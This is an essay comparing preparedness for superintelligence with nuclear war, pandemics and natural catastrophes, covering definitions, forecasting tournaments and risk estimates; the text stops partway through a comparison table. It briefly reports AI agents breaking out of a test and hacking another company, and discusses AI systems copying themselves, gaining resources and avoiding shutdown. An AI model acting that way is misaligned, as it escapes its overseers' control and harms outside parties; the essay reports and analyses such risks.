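# Is society preparing for superintelligence as it prepares for other civilisation-scale dangers?

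## What is being compared, and what would it mean to be prepared?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No laboratory has built one yet, but many AI researchers expect one within decades, and some within years. A growing number of politicians now discuss it together with nuclear war, severe pandemics and asteroid impacts, as something that could set civilisation back or end it. Governments sign nuclear treaties, write pandemic plans and track asteroids. Informed people disagree about whether governments prepare for superintelligence in proportion to the danger, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

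### Superintelligence and general intelligence

Most writers quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human thought, repeats his qualification that the definition leaves open how such an intellect would be built and whether it would have conscious experience. The definition therefore avoids a common objection, held by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cites, that general intelligence requires the capacity to feel. That may be true in some sense of "intelligence", but Bostrom's definition concerns performance, and a machine could outwit people without feeling anything.

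Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, is a lower bar than superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), proposes a threshold for each. It sets AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. The 2010 limit stops the human team from winning by building a superintelligence first. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person, but it does not qualify as a superintelligence because it does nothing else.

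These neat thresholds suggest an agreement about AGI that does not exist. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight rival definitions. Language models drafted the study's text and the researchers checked it. A forecast is nearly useless without its definition, because the date can depend heavily on which one is used. In one survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

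How quickly superintelligence would follow AGI is a separate question, and the answer affects how much warning society would have. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Its speed depends on how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If ability x grows at a constant rate, dx/dt = kx, it grows exponentially and stays finite at every date. If instead dx/dt = kx², the growth rate rises with x, and x reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(kx₀), where x₀ is the starting level. Genewein and colleagues think that in any real, finite system frictions would slow growth well before that point, but that nobody knows where.

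### Arrival, going badly, extinction

Three events often get run together: that superintelligence arrives, that its arrival goes badly, and that it causes human extinction. Each can happen without the next. The probability of extinction through superintelligence is therefore a product:

P(extinction) = P(arrival) × P(goes badly, given arrival) × P(extinction, given that it goes badly)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna thinks superintelligence is certain to arrive, that its arrival has a 20% chance of leading to a bad outcome, and that a bad outcome has a 10% chance of meaning extinction. Ben puts the same three chances at 10%, 50% and 40%. Both therefore put the overall chance of extinction at 2%, and a single figure for "AI risk" would make their views look the same. But Anna puts the chance of a bad outcome that people survive at 18% and Ben puts it at 3%, so she has six times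 as much reason as Ben to prepare for one.

Arrival also has several stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when society measurably changes. The time between stages varies. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

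The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, describes four ways AI could go badly: malicious use, a race between companies or nations, accidents inside the organisations that develop AI, and systems that escape human control. The last begins with the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. Many of the outcomes the Center lists, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power, fall well short of extinction, and some don't require superintelligence. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quoted in November 2026, denies that superintelligence is coming and sees the danger in the people who control AI. Someone who holds that view can still want a great deal of preparation, but of a different kind.

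### Catastrophic and existential risk

The United States Congress defined existential risk and global catastrophic risk in law in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. Under the U.S. Code, existential risk means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk means the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The second definition therefore includes extinction, though most of the events it covers would leave survivors.

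Philosophers usually define existential risk more broadly than the Act does. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, included threats that could "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life" as well as threats of extinction. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even if the population doubled, but only a global catastrophe under the Act. This difference matters for AI in particular because one of the outcomes people fear is a permanent loss of human control, which need not kill everyone.

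Climate change shows how much the strict wording matters. Congress required a government assessment of six dangers, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) prepared at RAND. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) reads their findings as a rejection of the claim that climate change is existential. The assessment cites one proposed threshold for a catastrophic health risk, the death of a quarter of the population or about two billion people, and finds no study that suggests a single event on that scale. Although Pielke welcomes the conclusion he draws, his reading is a useful warning that "existential" can mean something very different in a speech than in a statute.

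### The dangers on the list

The six dangers in RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* are AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Three years earlier, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* used much the same list but also included ecological collapse.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes are natural dangers with a base rate, because craters and ash layers record how often such events happened in the past and so help us estimate how often they will happen again. Human effort cannot make an eruption more likely, but the probability of man-made dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change depends on what people do. *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, an Argentine reposting of the RAND findings, projects constant or falling risk from the two natural dangers over the coming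 decade and rising risk from the other four. Superintelligence is also a man-made danger, but it has no base rate because it has never happened.

People also compare superintelligence with changes that could turn out well or badly, such as contact with extraterrestrials, brain emulation (running a working copy of a particular person's brain as software) and a much longer human lifespan. Stephen Hawking and three colleagues made the comparison with extraterrestrials well known in 2014. Preventing superintelligence, unlike deflecting an asteroid, would mean giving up whatever good it might have done. Its supporters expect cures for diseases and an end to scarcity. They may expect too much, as Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would have physical limits and might not lead to a cure for ageing or to brain uploading.

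### Four tasks of preparedness

Preparedness is the ability to foresee a danger, prevent it, respond to it and recover from it. For a pandemic, foreseeing means working out which pathogens could spread and watching for them, for instance by testing wastewater, a measure the Center for AI Safety recommends. Preventing means stopping an outbreak before it starts, with secure laboratories and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Responding means isolating people who fall ill and providing hospital beds and a vaccine. Recovering takes longest. It means reopening schools, working through postponed operations and paying down government debt, and it should include rewriting the pandemic plan.

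The same tasks look unbalanced when the danger is superintelligence. Foreseeing consists of forecasts and of tests on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or carrying out more than half of AI research. They argue that even annual assessments would be too slow if change came in the late 2020s, whereas the 2022 Act requires a new report every ten years. Prevention could mean solving the alignment problem, restricting access to dangerous systems, or not building them. Response could mean shutting a system down or containing a cyberattack.

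The analogy with a pandemic fails for the worst AI outcomes, because nobody recovers from extinction, and perhaps nobody recovers from a permanent loss of control. A country can recover from lesser harms, such as a blackout or a financial crash that an AI system caused. People ordinarily improve safety by learning from accidents, as when investigators study a plane crash and the next aircraft is safer. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that this approach is ineffective for existential risks because of their features. Preparing for the worst outcomes therefore depends almost entirely on foresight and prevention. For the lesser ones, resilience also matters a great deal. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working, whatever the cause; stored food, for example, is useful after either a volcanic eruption or a war.

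Preparing for a danger doesn't require agreement on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first settling its odds; they ask whether a scenario is plausible, consequential and demanding. This approach is sensible but incomplete, because there isn't enough money to prepare for every plausible disaster, and planners eventually have to rank them.

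### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good, popularised a test for this. Importance is the good that solving a problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives relative to its size. One common version multiplies the three:

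good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving good per dollar. The final factor is neglectedness. An extra $1 million enlarges a $100 million field by 1% and a $10 billion field by 0.01%. If the two problems are equally important, and a 1% increase in resources solves the same share of each, the money does a hundred times more good in the smaller field.

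That "if" may not hold. A field may be small because nobody knows what to do in it, in which case its neglect is a symptom of low tractability and not a reason to spend more there. Some problems also need a large effort before any of it helps, as half a vaccine factory protects no one. The test also ranks uses of the next dollar without setting the total, so a society could rank every danger correctly and still spend far too little, or too much, on all of them.

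The test separates disputes about superintelligence that are easily confused. Someone who thinks extinction is very improbable is disputing importance, while someone who thinks it is too early to do useful work is disputing tractability. The AI researcher Andrew Ng was making the second point when, according to Brookings, he compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars.

### From a scholars' list to an election issue

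The comparison is about a quarter of a century old, and AI was at first one of many dangers considered. Bostrom's 2002 paper treated both machine intelligence and nuclear holocaust as threats to humanity's future. The astronomer Martin Rees doubted in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilisation would survive the next hundred years unharmed. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American federal judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to disasters that are very unlikely but would do enormous harm.

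The comparison became prominent on 30 May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a single sentence calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The sentence gives no probability or date and does not mention superintelligence. It ranks the risk as a priority alongside the others without claiming that the dangers are equal. The press release went further. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, made the claim about proportion most plainly when he asked for the same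 level of effort that the world had given to nuclear risk.

Official interest then faded, and at the Paris summit in early 2025 policymakers turned to other AI risks. The Brookings commentary supported this shift, arguing that no evidence showed AI agents to be close to doing research even at a technician's level. Such evidence now exists. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts and nearly a thousand vulnerabilities that AI found in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. These results do not amount to superintelligence, but an argument for waiting now needs a better premise. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and almost 65,000 people signed it.

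Mainstream politicians began to respond in the late summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, and a researcher leaving Anthropic published a warning that went viral. Dozens of members of Congress from both parties offered proposals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management opened an inquiry into the hack. On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026).

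Journalists also compared AI with older dangers. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz contrasted Washington's light regulation of AI with the Atomic Energy Commission and the arms control treaties of the Cold War. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* noted that Congress and the White House had worked together on Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. Both were responses to disasters already under way, and it is easier to get a legislature to respond to a disaster than to prevent one. Senator Mark Warner told the agency, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

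Wiblin, an advocate of regulation, estimates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason people voted against the president's party in the midterm elections that November. He also cites polling in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

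## How likely is superintelligence, and how likely are other catastrophes?

### Dangers with a long record

Geologists and astronomers estimate the chance of a natural catastrophe largely by counting past ones. In an assessment of six dangers ordered by Congress, RAND estimates that asteroids some 30 metres across, which could devastate a city, hit Earth about once every 100 years on average. Asteroids of 300 metres, big enough to devastate a country, hit about once every 100,000 years, and those of 3 kilometres, which would cause devastation worldwide, about once every 10 million years. A supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, occurs about once every 15,000 years.

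If such events happen at random and at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in T years is

P = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

where τ is the average interval. Over a century this gives 63% for a 30-metre asteroid (some centuries get two and others none), 0.1% for a 300-metre one and 0.001% for a 3-kilometre one. For a supereruption it gives about 0.7%, so a supereruption is several hundred times likelier than an asteroid impact that devastates the world.

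Counting past events gives only an average chance. Astronomers can follow a particular asteroid and work out whether it will hit, as they did with 2024 YR4, so the chance for a known object can end up far above or below that average. Volcanologists can't do the same for an eruption centuries away. The intervals between events also don't measure how much harm the next one would do. No supereruption has happened since the world came to depend on international trade for its food. Mani, Erwin and Johnson argue in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the danger from eruptions and impacts has grown as societies have become more complex, and that people often underestimate it.

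### Nuclear war and pandemics

Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, in 1945. The 81 years since then without a nuclear attack are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance p of an attack is the same every year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81, which stays above 5% for any p up to 3.6%. A yearly chance of 3.6% would make a nuclear attack before 2100 about 93% likely, so the record is compatible with anything from a negligible risk to near-certainty. RAND found that published estimates of the chance of nuclear war in the 21st century also range widely, from negligible to more than 80%. The yearly chance isn't actually constant, since it depends on the decisions of a few leaders and can change quickly.

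Pandemics have a longer record, but much of it comes from a time when conditions were different. RAND says that global travel, closer contact with animals that carry disease and the ability to design pathogens raise the risk, while better medicine lowers it. It found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence about laboratory accidents or deliberately engineered pathogens. Estimates for those therefore rely more on guesses about human intentions than on counts of past outbreaks.

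### Judging a danger with no record

Superintelligence has no record at all, and every estimate of its danger is somebody's judgement. Some people build theirs in steps. Rose Hadshar, in a write-up for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how to make better forecasts, sets out the working of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He considered powerful AI systems that can plan and act strategically. He gave a 65% chance that such systems become possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to build them. He gave 40% to the claim that safe versions would be much harder to build than versions that seek power but look attractive anyway. Finally, he gave 65% to some of the systems seeking power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion. Each figure assumes that the steps before it have happened, so he could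 multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

He then judges how likely the damage is to grow into a permanent loss of human control, which brings his estimate of existential catastrophe down to about 5%. Working in steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it adds no evidence. Someone who thinks each of the four figures should be half as large would end up with an estimate below 1%.

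RAND estimated likelihoods only where its researchers thought this feasible, and they gave no number for AI. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain because it depends on what people decide about the safety and use of AI, and they found little data or rigorous modelling. They expect the danger from AI to rise over the coming decade but could not say confidently by how much. Some of the other dangers are much better understood. Physicists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well, and climate models are good enough for RAND to put the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1%.

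RAND did not build the assessment around probabilities, partly because the evidence was sparse. Its researchers doubted that even careful, structured interviews with experts would produce trustworthy numbers for something so new. They also thought that the six dangers arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they described how each danger could unfold, what it would do and where people could intervene. They warned that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean a low probability.

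RAND's choice makes sense for officials who are looking for ways to intervene. It is less helpful to officials who must divide a budget between the six dangers, because any division implies a view about how likely each one is. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, says in an interview that people who debate policy on these risks already assume the risks are big enough to matter, but seldom state how big they think the risks are (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

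### The estimates side by side

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at one in six, and the chance of one from AI at one in ten. Karger notes that these are the forecasts of one person, who isn't a specialist in every field he covers. In a 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but people still quote the 2020 figures.

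Later estimates come from groups. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with specialists in each danger and with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked them in 2023 about dates and outcomes. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave estimates before a summit on the subject.

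| Who, and when | What would count | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 2120 | AI 10%; engineered pandemics 3.3%; nuclear war 0.1%; natural pandemics 0.01%; other natural dangers 0.01%; any cause 16.7% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Nuclear war 4%; AI 2.13%; pandemics 1.8%; natural dangers 0.05%; any cause 9% |
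| XPT experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | AI 12%; any cause 20% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 2100 | AI 0.38%; nuclear war 0.074%; pandemics 0.012%; natural dangers 0.0043%; any cause 1% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | AI 3%; nuclear war 0.55%; any cause 6% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Advanced AI leads to an outcome as bad as extinction | No date | 38% to 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least 10% |
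| FRI's group of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Concerned members 20%; sceptics 0.12% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The rows give probabilities for different events. Ord's definition includes catastrophes that people survive, and his period is twenty years longer than the tournament's, so his figures should be higher than the extinction forecasts even if everyone agreed about the risks. But these differences cannot explain most of the gap. For AI, Hadshar lists published estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from 10% down to 0.0005%, a 20,000-fold range.

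The groups also differ in who belongs to them. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk have built their careers around the belief that the risk is large. Their 25% estimate is useful evidence of what committed specialists think, but they aren't a representative sample of informed people. AI researchers in general are more hopeful. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that machines able to outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, although almost half of that 68% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

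### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT is the most careful attempt so far to estimate all these dangers in the same way. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Bridget Williams, in another FRI post, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

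The organisers spent about six months on definitions, and Karger says that defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe alone took three pages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed them online, first in separate groups and then together. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the task. The economist Matt Clancy used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) to study whether science is worth its dangers. He calls them the gold standard for estimates of biological catastrophe, but adds that this doesn't make them correct.

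FRI could not wait until 2100 to award its tournament prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions that run beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. They could also win money for persuasive written arguments. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also good at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The method could also favour people who know the other participants. Superforecasters scored better because they predicted other superforecasters better, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

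The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed least about nuclear war and most about AI. The median chance of extinction from AI was 3% among AI experts, of whom there were only 29, and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts gives the implied chance that such a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. These ratios are only a rough guide to what any one forecaster believed, but the difference makes sense because a hostile AI could keep looking for survivors after the initial catastrophe, whereas nuclear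 attacks would stop when the war ended.

Ord thinks AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think it is five times as dangerous. Hadshar, whose post gives these figures, writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree about the relative size of the risks, if not their absolute size, but they disagree about at least these two. The difference would matter to someone deciding how to split money between AI and nuclear war.

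The forecasts for natural dangers also seem reasonable given the geological record. If supereruptions happen once every 15,000 years on average, the chance of one between 2022 and 2100 is about 0.5%. Superforecasters put the chance of any natural catastrophe at 0.05%. Unless they disputed that eruption rate, they must have believed that at most one supereruption in ten would kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

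### Why nobody changed their mind

The organisers had hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead to shared estimates. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the estimates converged very little after months of debate and millions of words. People who worried about AI found many ways they considered plausible for it to kill everyone, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. They added that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Sceptics replied that the logistics would be extremely hard and that an AI would have little reason to attack the remote places where millions of people live. They also argued that people would defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, but neither side could test the other's claims.

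Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. Perfectly rational forecasters who share their evidence should move towards each other, but people who look for evidence that confirms their views may not, especially when the question resolves so far in the future that they will never be shown to be wrong. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit the danger really being decades away, as many worried people believed in 2022.

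The sample may have widened the gap between experts and superforecasters. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential catastrophe with strangers may be unusually open to believing it could happen. Commenters who had taken part in the forecasting also blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments, often hasty, and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply.

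The way the question is asked also affects every small number in the table. When FRI asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. People asked for a percentage probably start from familiar ones, like the chance of rain, and have trouble going as low as one in a million. FRI staff expect this to affect specialists and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but a bias that large could shrink a great deal and still matter. Karger said in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez that most forecasting research concerns events with a true chance between 20% and 80%, and that nobody yet knows how best to ask about rare ones.

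### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. AI had advanced faster than either superforecasters or experts expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

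The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about other technologies, so general caution does not fully explain their mistake. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Neither group did better individually than two crude rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. FRI also found that forecasters' accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100, for every danger.

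This removes the best reason to side with the superforecasters, their record of accuracy, but gives no reason to side with the experts. The 38 questions concern benchmarks, energy costs and similar measures over two or three years. Predicting them well may require very different skills from predicting whether people could control a superintelligence. The next questions resolve in 2030, and even those results will be weak evidence about extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and experts at 0.35%. If none occurs by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts 99.65%, so the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

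The mistake about AI progress could explain some of the superforecasters' low figures, since people who think AGI is far away have less reason to fear it this century. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as deeply. Superforecasters then raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. These answers suggest that if superforecasters accepted that AGI was coming soon, they would put the risk at around 1%. That is still well below the experts' estimate, but large enough to justify heavy spending in some cost-benefit studies.

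According to Karger, the 22 members of FRI's group each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours examining the disagreement and understood one another's arguments well by the end. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and should bring the two sides closer together. The best one they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown, but it would close only about one percentage point of a 25-point gap. Sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said that if it happened they would raise their estimate of the danger from 0.1% to 1%. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026, which meets only part of the description in the question.

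The sceptics and concerned members of the same group largely agreed on how capable AI would become. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned members 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. Asked about the next thousand years, sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned members 40%, that AI would cause extinction or a collapse in population and wellbeing. If the risk were spread evenly over the thousand years, 30% would imply nearly 3% by 2100, more than twenty times what the sceptics gave for this century. Even allowing for the wider definition of catastrophe in the thousand-year question, the sceptics evidently expected the danger to come much later. They have a case for preparing more slowly, but little case for not preparing at all.

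Forecasters have also tried to estimate the chances of bad outcomes other than extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert thought that if AI progressed rapidly, there was a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, experts expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

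### When might it arrive?

Most published forecasts are for AGI, and the predicted dates have generally moved closer. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), the median expert gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts uses a more demanding definition, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, its respondents gave even odds of this by 2060. In 2023, they gave even odds by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. The median forecast for AGI among the summit attendees of February 2026 was 2033.

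So informed people in 2026 can choose dates from the early 2030s to the middle of the century or later, depending partly on whom they trust and partly on the definition they use. The researchers' answers are inconsistent, because their dates for machines that are better at every task and for the full automation of labour are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is presumably a collection of tasks. Neither date therefore deserves much weight on its own. The change between surveys may be more informative, because the answers moved by thirteen years in a single year while the questions stayed the same.

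Superintelligence needs a further step. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching the human level. Combining this with the later survey's even odds for 2047 gives

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

as a rough lower bound on the chance of superintelligence by 2077. The sum mixes medians from two surveys and assumes that an early arrival of AGI wouldn't slow what follows. It is a lower bound because AGI might also arrive after 2047 and lead to superintelligence more quickly. Even so, it is a long way from both certainty and fantasy.

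Recent progress is a reason to prefer the earlier dates. When researchers answered in 2023, no AI system had won a mathematics gold medal. What AI systems did in 2026, including producing hundreds of manuscripts and software repairs, goes well beyond that school contest. Forecasts from 2022 or 2023 therefore rest on evidence that is very old for this field. FRI has since set up a standing panel to track how experts' views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel had completed three rounds of questions on AI progress, science and social effects by late 2025. Asking the same people repeatedly should at least show whether a new date reflects a change of mind or a change of sample.

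### The case against superintelligence

Some XPT participants doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. They argued that the steady gains from larger models might stop and further progress might need new breakthroughs. They also pointed to the poor record of forecasts about advanced AI. People in the field did promise too much for decades, but the tournament's own mistakes were to underestimate progress. Past errors are therefore a reason for wide uncertainty more than for expecting advanced AI to arrive late.

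In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and over decades. A new method has to become a useful product, and people then have to change how they work, which takes much longer than building the model. Hospitals and courts have good reasons to adopt software slowly, such as the harm a mistake can do. High test scores exaggerate what AI can do in a real job, where much of the work is hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to treating intelligence as a single scale on which machines will pass us. They focus instead on the power to change the world, which people have always gained through tools and could keep gaining through AI. They expect companies and governments to keep control of AI with ordinary methods such as monitoring, audits and limits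 on what a system may access.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it works, without waiting for an outside institution such as a hospital to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI systems must learn from use in the world, where feedback is slow. The dispute then depends on how much of AI research needs such feedback. Medicine and politics need a lot of it, but mathematics and programming seem to need little, since a computer can check many of the answers.

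The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He points out that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If AI made nine-tenths of research work instantaneous and left the remaining tenth as slow as before, research would go only ten times faster. Thorstad also expects limits on energy and hardware, and thinks large increases in computing power may bring only modest gains in intelligence.

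His argument changes the equation of growth. Suppose that ability x still helps to improve itself, but with diminishing returns, so that

dx/dt = k√x

Starting from x₀, this gives

x(t) = (√x₀ + kt/2)²

If ability x starts at 1 and k = 1 per year, then with diminishing returns, dx/dt = k√x, ability after ten years is 36 times its starting level. With constant returns, dx/dt = kx, it is about 22,000 times that level, and with increasing returns, dx/dt = kx², it becomes infinite after one year. The dispute over an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the exponent of x, which nobody has measured.

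Defenders of the intelligence explosion reply that ideas became harder to find while the human population limited the number of researchers. They argue that AI systems good enough to do research could copy themselves by the million. The extra researchers might outweigh the harder problems, at least for a time. Thorstad's bottlenecks still apply if the copies have to wait for the same experiment or share the same chips. AI researchers are divided on the argument for an intelligence explosion. In the 2022 survey, 54% thought it at least about as likely to be right as wrong.

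Neither outcome would settle whether superintelligence is possible. Under the equation with diminishing returns, ability never explodes, but it keeps growing and eventually passes any given level, including superintelligence, unless some physical limit stops it first. Someone persuaded by Thorstad should expect superintelligence to approach more slowly and with more warning, and should ask what society would do with the extra years.

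## How large could the effects be, for better and for worse?

A danger's effects matter as much as its likelihood, and the number of deaths doesn't capture all of them. The table compares severe cases of each danger on five features. The entries are rough judgements, because most of these events have never happened in the modern world.

| | Nuclear war | Severe pandemic | Giant asteroid or supereruption | Superintelligence |
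|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Millions to billions | Millions to nearly everyone, if someone engineers several pathogens | Millions to billions | None to everyone |
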